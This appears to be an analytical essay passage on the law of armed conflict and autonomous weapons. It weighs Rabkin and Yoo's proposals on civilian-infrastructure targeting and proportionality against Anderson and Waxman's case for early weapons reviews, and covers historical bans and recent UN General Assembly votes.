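The principle of distinction limits coercion because it protects civilian property as well as civilians. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Rabkin and Yoo would keep the ban on targeting civilians, which they call "certainly a moral duty", but they find the principle "less compelling" for property. States, they write, "should prefer an attack on civilian infrastructure" to an attack on military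 facilities if it takes less force and carries less risk of serious death and destruction. The possible targets they name include power plants, "financially sensitive locations", railway tracks, and road junctions where the damage would mainly hold up civilian traffic.

In *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?*, Vitkowsky (2017) calls this probably the book's most radical legal claim. The claim was Yoo's as well as his co-author's. When KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, interviewed Yoo about the book, its programme note gave the targeting of civilian infrastructure as his example of a rule to reconsider.

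Rabkin and Yoo argue that states already make such attacks and disguise them. In the Kosovo war NATO hit power stations, bridges and television towers, and lawyers defended this by saying that the armed forces used them too. The American general Michael Short said bluntly that he had wanted the power off and the bridges down on the first night, so that Belgrade's leading citizens would ask Milosevic what the war was for. Rabkin and Yoo would rather governments admitted such aims openly. They have a point. Almost any power station can be called "dual-use", so the label gives very little protection. But governments could just as well apply the label more strictly.

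Kosovo is also weak evidence that attacks on infrastructure *work*. Milosevic gave in after 78 days of attacks on both his army and Serbia's civilian networks, so we cannot tell from the outcome which attacks persuaded him.

Existing law may already allow some of what Rabkin and Yoo want. In 2005 a claims commission at The Hague ruled that Ethiopia had acted lawfully when it bombed an Eritrean power plant. The commission wrote that few military advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict" that was adding to the casualties every day. Rabkin and Yoo want the United States to publicise the ruling. Like them, the commission treated pressure on a government as a military advantage, but it was considering economic losses from attacks on military objectives. Their proposal would also cover a plant with no military use.

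### A new proportionality test

Rabkin and Yoo would replace the proportionality rule as well. They think it is unworkable to ask commanders to assign a value to a civilian life and weigh it against military gains. They also think the rule is too narrow, because it does not clearly let commanders count the benefit of persuading an enemy government to give up.

Rabkin and Yoo would judge an attack by whether all military and civilian losses "significantly outweigh" its benefits in bringing the conflict to an earlier and less destructive end. Those benefits include territory, lives saved, strategic gains and "success in pressuring an enemy's leaders to concede". They would give the attacker considerable latitude if the attack does not endanger civilian lives.

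Including *all* military losses significantly changes the present rule, under which the deaths of enemy soldiers do not count against an attack and usually form part of its military advantage. Rabkin and Yoo appear to count these deaths as a cost, which is humane towards soldiers. But the new test does not solve the problem they complain about, because a commander would still have to weigh lives against advantages, and would also have to guess how a foreign government would react to a blackout.

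A hypothetical case shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose a state can attack either a barracks or a power station and expects either attack to help equally in ending the war. The attack on the barracks would kill 60 soldiers and 5 civilians who live next door. The attack on the power station, which supplies only homes and shops, would kill 2 workers.

Under current law the barracks is a military objective, and five civilian deaths are probably not excessive for an attack that removes 60 soldiers. The power station contributes nothing to military action, so the law forbids attacking it even if nobody would die. Proportionality never comes into it. (If the station also powered an air-defence radar it might become a military objective, and the attacker would then have to weigh the expected civilian harm.)

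Rabkin and Yoo would count 65 deaths from the barracks strike and 2 from the power station strike. Since the benefits are equal, they would have the state attack the power station. This is the best case for their proposal, and it is hard to dismiss because 63 more people survive.

The answer changes once the blackout itself starts to kill people:

| Deaths from the blackout | Total deaths, power station | Total deaths, barracks | Lower total | Civilian deaths, power station / barracks |
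|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 65 | Power station | 2 / 5 |
| 20 | 22 | 65 | Power station | 22 / 5 |
| 63 | 65 | 65 | Equal | 65 / 5 |
| 100 | 102 | 65 | Barracks | 102 / 5 |

If every death counts the same, the barracks strike becomes preferable when the blackout causes more than 63 deaths. But the power station strike kills more civilians than the barracks strike once the blackout causes four deaths. If the blackout causes between 4 and 62 deaths, the approach spares soldiers at the expense of civilians.

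Rabkin and Yoo could avoid much of this by giving civilians more weight. If one civilian death counts as much as *w* soldiers' deaths, the two attacks are equally bad when the blackout kills 3 + 60/*w* people, which is 33 if *w* is 2 and 9 if *w* is 10. They don't specify a weight, though they write that tactics with large civilian death tolls need "a very high burden of justification".

The other strike could still be lawful even if the barracks were the better target, because their proportionality test compares each attack's harm with its own benefits. Suppose the blackout kills 100 people, for a total of 102, but would save 500 lives if it ended the war early. If it is certain to work, the benefits far exceed the harm. If it has one chance in ten, the expected saving is 50 lives and the harm is about twice the benefit. It is unclear whether that is "significantly" more. The attack's legality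 could therefore depend on a prediction about politics in the enemy's capital.

### Hospitals and escalation

Vitkowsky, a New York lawyer who liked the book, thinks deaths from a blackout will rarely be close to zero. Traffic lights fail, ambulances arrive late, and hospital patients lose the machines that keep them alive. While he was writing, Texas hospitals were evacuating infants from intensive care ahead of Hurricane Harvey, fearing that a power cut would stop their respirators. In a second review, published by the Federalist Society as *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*, he adds that bringing down a stock exchange could be as disruptive as bombing a city.

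Rabkin and Yoo come closest to answering this in the book's chapter on cyber weapons, where they imagine cutting a country's power for "a few days" and stress that such attacks are often reversible. In chapter 5 they add that drones could disable a grid by hitting critical components without permanently destroying the whole network. A short blackout would kill fewer people than a long one, but a patient whose respirator stops in the first hour could still die, and a transformer blown up by a drone must be repaired or replaced before it works again.

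Keeping a blackout short also makes it less coercive, since a government may simply wait out a three-day power cut. In the 1991 Gulf War the American-led coalition destroyed virtually all of Iraq's electric grid, but had to keep returning to its targets because the Iraqis could rebuild them. Rabkin and Yoo suggest that robots might "take and hold" such facilities to prevent repairs. That would increase the pressure, but it would also prolong the blackout, and the attack was supposed to be humane because the blackout was short.

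Vitkowsky's other objection is that precise weapons can have unpredictable political effects, because one government may intend an attack as a restrained signal and another may treat it as the start of a war. Rabkin and Yoo have a better answer to this objection. They argue that an attack on an enemy's air defences or command network can look like preparation for an invasion, whereas a blackout leaves its armed forces intact and may reassure its leaders that the attacker does not want to destroy them. This is a serious consideration against a nuclear-armed state. But they also report that the United States is prepared to use military force in response to a cyber attack that kills people or does substantial damage. It might therefore respond to a deadly blackout with force, and other governments might too.

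### An old argument about submarines

Perez objects that Rabkin and Yoo "treat theoretical possibilities as morally certain outcomes". This is a little unfair to their passages on autonomous weapons, which often use "may" and "could", but it fits their confident forecasts about what precision will achieve. Perez prefers the approach of Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09. Scharre describes teams of people and machines in which a person helps to operate the weapon, makes the moral judgments and can intervene if circumstances change. Such a team might deliver much of the precision Rabkin and Yoo want without giving up the human decision.

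He also compares them to German lawyers in the First World War. The existing rules required a warship to save a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. Submarines could rarely do this safely, so the Germans argued that the rules did not apply to them, and that using maximum force to end the war quickly was the humane course anyway. The British replied that the duty to save people applied to every kind of vessel. Rabkin and Yoo reason much as the Germans did about new weapons and short wars. Their proposal is milder, since they keep the ban on attacking civilians and aim at property, but the barracks example shows that a rule about property can still lead to civilian deaths. They would probably answer that attempts to regulate submarine warfare failed, a point they make elsewhere in the chapter.

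Perez's last worry is about democracy. A government that fights with robots needs fewer soldiers, so it may need less support from its citizens before it goes to war. The savings Rabkin and Yoo welcome could therefore weaken one restraint on foolish wars, which is that leaders must persuade voters to risk their lives.

Their main examples of coercion, Serbia and Iraq, also involve a powerful coalition attacking a much weaker state. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that when two sides have similar technology and are fighting for survival, each escalates in response to the other, and only large numbers of people can decide the war. Using a blackout to coerce a country is much riskier when that country can black out American cities in return.

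## New treaties, weapons reviews and shared norms

In 2013, Anderson and Waxman were no more supportive of a treaty on autonomous weapons than Rabkin and Yoo, who want to change much more of the law of war. *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* calls ambitions for a treaty "regulating or prohibiting" these weapons misguided. This rejects both the ban treaty that Human Rights Watch wanted and a regulatory treaty, which would permit the weapons but limit their design or use. The two pairs differ mainly over what governments should do while there is no treaty.

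### The case against a treaty

Anderson and Waxman expect a treaty to win "wide superficial acceptance" but to have little effect on the states most likely to build the weapons. Some governments might want the United States to move faster, because they expect their adversaries to have fewer scruples. Governments that favour limits would struggle to define them, since the human role will shrink in small steps. Cheating would be tempting because a state that secretly kept a forbidden weapon would gain an edge over states that gave it up, and because much of the underlying technology also has civilian uses. A treaty that stopped research would also forfeit any benefit to civilians.

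Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain why cheating would be easy. An army that can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without one. The two versions would look almost identical from outside, so to tell them apart an observer would have to know how the army trains its operators and whether they have any real chance to intervene.

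Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, suggested a moratorium, a milder step than a ban, under which states would suspend testing, production and use until they had agreed on a legal framework. Anderson, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that a moratorium has many of the same faults as a ban. It would still require a workable line between "autonomous" and "highly automated", and it would attract the states with the least invested in the weapons.

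The law of war already relies on words as vague as "excessive", so a blurred definition can't by itself rule out a treaty. The objection is far stronger when combined with the verification problem, because a state accused of breaking the treaty could always reply that a soldier was watching the screen. The argument about lost benefits counts against banning research, but a treaty could prohibit only certain uses, such as attacks on people in cities, and still allow missile defence and undersea weapons.

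Anderson and Waxman consider a similar idea, a protocol specifying how much automation is acceptable in each kind of operation. They object mostly to the timing. Its provisions would have to be specific enough to guide engineers but general enough to survive years of technical change, and a rushed protocol would soon be obsolete or have little substance. This is a better reason to delay a treaty than to reject one altogether. By 2014, writing with Reisner, they had concluded that some international instrument was "probably needed eventually".

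### Reviews and standards before the weapons arrive

Anderson and Waxman would delay a treaty but start the legal work early. They call the wait-and-see view "shortsighted and faulty", chiefly because officials will find it hard to abandon a design on legal grounds once the government has settled on it and spent heavily. A late review may then become a way to justify what already exists. For example, a requirement that a weapon refer doubtful targets to an operator is cheap to meet at the design stage but expensive if the finished weapon has no secure radio link.

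Anderson and Waxman want the United States to insist that every state review new weapons, with "special scrutiny" for those that select and engage targets themselves. Such reviews can stop a project. Defense Department lawyers rejected blinding laser weapons in the 1990s and, reportedly, some cyber weapons later. Anderson and Waxman also want the Pentagon to publish its legal principles, its review procedures and the measures it uses to judge a weapon. It would keep test results secret from adversaries but share them with allies. In time, American standards might become the basis for export controls.

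The weapons review would have to change. Anderson's main worry in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* (2016) is that people will trust a system with more than it can lawfully do because it seems intelligent. A reviewer would need to know the system's error rate as a probability, the form reliability engineers use, and military lawyers do not necessarily work in those terms. Anderson regards this change as ordinary adaptation and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a radical break with the existing process.

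The 2014 article with Reisner arranges these ideas in three tiers, which are supposed to advance in parallel:

- **International.** At a minimum, states would affirm that the existing law of war governs autonomous weapons and that each weapon needs a legal review. They could go further and set out what a commander must know before using one, or require an override, a self-neutralising mechanism or a minimum standard for sensors.
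- **National.** Each state would write its own rules on the same questions and publish at least the general policy. Anderson and colleagues treat the Pentagon's 2012 directive as a step in this direction.
- **Industry and armed forces.** Manufacturers need to know what they may build, and armies need operating procedures and rules of engagement. Both should join the higher-level discussions, because often only they will understand the practical problems.

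The international instrument could be a new treaty, a protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or a manual. Whatever its form, they expect states to follow it only if it mostly records practices those states already share. They prefer to begin with informal talks because formal negotiations that start too early "tend to lock states into rigid political positions".

This plan is workable for countries that already take the law seriously, but several of the objections to a treaty also apply to it. If Russia or China would ignore a treaty, it is hard to see why either would follow an American statement of best practice. Anderson and Waxman answer that norms make selling or using unlawful weapons more diplomatically damaging, and help the United States govern its own programmes and fight alongside allies. The second part of that answer is stronger because it doesn't depend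 on persuading an adversary.

"Special scrutiny" also needs a definition of autonomy, which they think treaty negotiators could not agree on. The difficulty matters less in a weapons review, because if a reviewer wrongly classifies an automated weapon as autonomous, it only gets some extra testing, while the same mistake under a ban treaty would make it illegal.

The larger weakness of national standards is that a government can change them on its own. The Pentagon replaced its 2012 directive in 2023 without needing any foreign government's agreement. Rabkin and Yoo point out that the Defense Department's 2015 manual on the law of war expressly allows the department to change its interpretation later. A government can also break or abandon a treaty, but the other parties can then invoke the treaty's text. When the standards are national, outsiders can cite only what the government chose to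 publish.

### Rabkin and Yoo: experience first

Rabkin and Yoo would let the law develop more slowly. They say states have usually regulated weapons after using them, through customs that formed over many wars. They think governments will not agree to limit robots until they know how robots affect war and the balance of power. Until then, general principles such as the bans on wanton destruction and unnecessary suffering would apply.

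Rabkin and Yoo support this with ordinary law's distinction between rules and standards. Traditional contributory negligence is a rule under which an injured person who was even slightly at fault recovers nothing. Reasonableness is a standard, which lets a judge consider all the circumstances. Rules are easy to apply and predictable, but the people who write them must guess what future cases will look like. Rabkin and Yoo prefer standards in war because later decision-makers will know more, and because it matters more to get "right answers than fast answers". Their example of making rules too early is Additional Protocol I, since its drafters finished in 1977, before cruise missiles, satellite positioning and the internet.

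The example helps Rabkin and Yoo less than they suppose. Much of the Protocol's targeting law already consists of standards, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. Its provisions on which objects an army may attack are more like rules, and these are the provisions Rabkin and Yoo most want to change.

Flexible standards are also an odd fit for autonomous weapons. Someone must set a machine's limits on doubt and civilian deaths before launch, whereas a judge can decide after a battle whether a soldier acted reasonably. In software, a flexible standard becomes a set of fixed numbers, or a learned model that somebody has accepted as good enough. Rabkin and Yoo would say that later experience can improve those choices, but it can do so only for the next attack. This is the best reason to prefer Anderson and Waxman's early start.

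Rabkin and Yoo distrust even the weapons review. Article 36 requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances", and they argue that a literal reading would outlaw almost any weapon that somebody could misuse. They misread the article, which requires a state to find out in which circumstances a weapon would be unlawful. A weapon that fails in cities may still pass at sea. Their complaint is stronger as a political prediction, since campaigners can use the early stages of a review to attack a weapon before anyone knows what it can do.

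Rabkin and Yoo's own advice would also require something like a review. In *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives*, they say that nations should weigh gains in accuracy against "any risk that robots will run amok", which no government can do without testing the robots. The remaining disagreement is over whether autonomy justifies extra legal scrutiny, and whether the United States should try to settle standards with other countries before it has much experience with the weapons.

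### The Tallinn Manual

The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding guide to how international law applies to cyber warfare, shows what that disagreement means in practice. A NATO-backed research centre in Estonia commissioned a group of legal experts to write it, and Schmitt edited it. Anderson and Waxman suggest the project as a possible model for autonomous weapons, though they note that lawyers may disagree more about the legal framework for cyber warfare than about the one for these weapons.

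Rabkin and Yoo think the experts drew conclusions that the evidence did not yet support. No state had fought an acknowledged cyber war, so there was almost no state practice on which to base customary law. The manual nevertheless applies the targeting rules of Additional Protocol I and treats many of them as binding on countries that never joined the protocol. In a passage that Vitkowsky quotes, Rabkin and Yoo accuse the drafters of assuming away "the most important questions in a field that has just opened". One such question is whether a state that suffers a cyber attack may respond with a cyber attack on the attacker's civilian networks, if that would be the least destructive response.

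Yoo and Rabkin reasonably ask for evidence that a treaty rule has become customary international law, but they are less convincing when they object to applying old law to new technology at all. Their book describes the US Supreme Court applying an eighteenth-century guarantee against unreasonable searches to thermal imaging and GPS trackers. They reply that American courts can settle what the old words mean, while international law has no comparable institution.

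The 2014 proposal partly answers this objection. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman suggest a version of the Tallinn process with more direct participation and endorsement by states, so that governments, and not only professors, would back the text. This would not settle the underlying dispute. The Pentagon's 2015 manual keeps the Navy handbook's broad definition of a military objective, which many American allies reject, so a joint manual would have to leave that question open or record the disagreement.

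### Has law ever come before use?

Rabkin and Yoo begin their history of failed bans with the crossbow. A church council called for a ban in 1139, and the German king Conrad III made using it a capital crime, but commanders kept the weapon because it could pierce a knight's armour. Anderson and Waxman agree that the prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft also eroded, while rules about their use survived. Both pairs therefore expect armies to adopt a weapon that offers a large advantage.

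Poison gas is a more complicated case. In 1899 several European powers renounced shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas, but they fired them at each other in the First World War. A second treaty followed in 1925, after the world had seen the results. Rabkin and Yoo stress that states have used chemical weapons since, but concede that they have generally refrained from using them against each other. The order of events fits their theory, but the long record of restraint shows that a formal ban can still be worth having.

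Landmines were also used first and regulated later. Armies had laid them for decades before the Ottawa Convention of 1997. More than 160 countries have joined the convention, according to TRENDS Group's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) notes that campaigners against autonomous weapons cite it as a precedent. The convention shows that a large coalition can ban a common weapon without the United States. But campaigners against landmines had evidence of what mines did to civilians, and in 2013 nobody had comparable evidence about autonomous weapons.

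States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had deployed them, so law can precede use. But the ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and armies remain free to use lasers for other purposes. Rabkin and Yoo class blinding lasers with poisoned bullets, as weapons whose cruelty outweighs their military value. They argue that states accept limits when a weapon gives nobody much of an advantage.

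That explanation fits the evidence better than their broader claim that regulation must wait for experience. It also counts against a ban on all autonomous weapons, which offer speed and resistance to jamming. A narrower ban might have a better chance, such as one on weapons that fire at people in cities without any means of recognising civilians. But Anderson and Waxman warn that even such a weapon could give its user a significant advantage, so the comparison with lasers is imperfect.

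Rabkin and Yoo add that nobody yet knows which countries will gain most from robots, and think this makes agreement less likely. But the uncertainty could instead make agreement more likely, because a government that might lose an arms race may be more willing to accept limits than one that is sure of winning.

### The talks at the United Nations

When states met in Geneva in May 2014, they spent much of the discussion on "meaningful human control", the idea that a person must play a real part in each decision to use lethal force. Anderson and his co-authors reject it as a first principle. They argue that it is redundant if it only restates distinction and proportionality, and that it conflicts with the purpose of those rules if it requires a human even where a machine would kill fewer civilians. This objection is good against a permanent principle but weaker against a temporary precaution,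 since a state may reasonably want a person involved until it knows how well the machine performs.

Anderson also finds the urgency puzzling. By 2016 states had used cyber weapons and the weapons were spreading, but governments showed little interest in a cyber treaty. Yet they were already discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons, which were largely hypothetical. This contrast fits poorly with Rabkin and Yoo's theory that interest in regulation follows experience, although governments had only discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons, not signed one.

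Later votes bear out Anderson and Waxman's forecast of broad support without the states that matter most. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour and Russia against. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views but did not prohibit anything. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a further resolution by 156 votes to 5, and this time both the United States and Russia voted against it.

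The American reversal fits both pairs of authors' prediction that leading military powers would resist a treaty. It is harder to reconcile with Anderson and Waxman's hope that Washington would lead other countries towards shared standards. A government that opposes a treaty can still publish its own rules and compare them with its allies' rules, but it will have more trouble persuading the 156 states on the other side that its restraint will last. Those states have little leverage in the Geneva talks, which proceed by consensus, so a single government can block a protocol.
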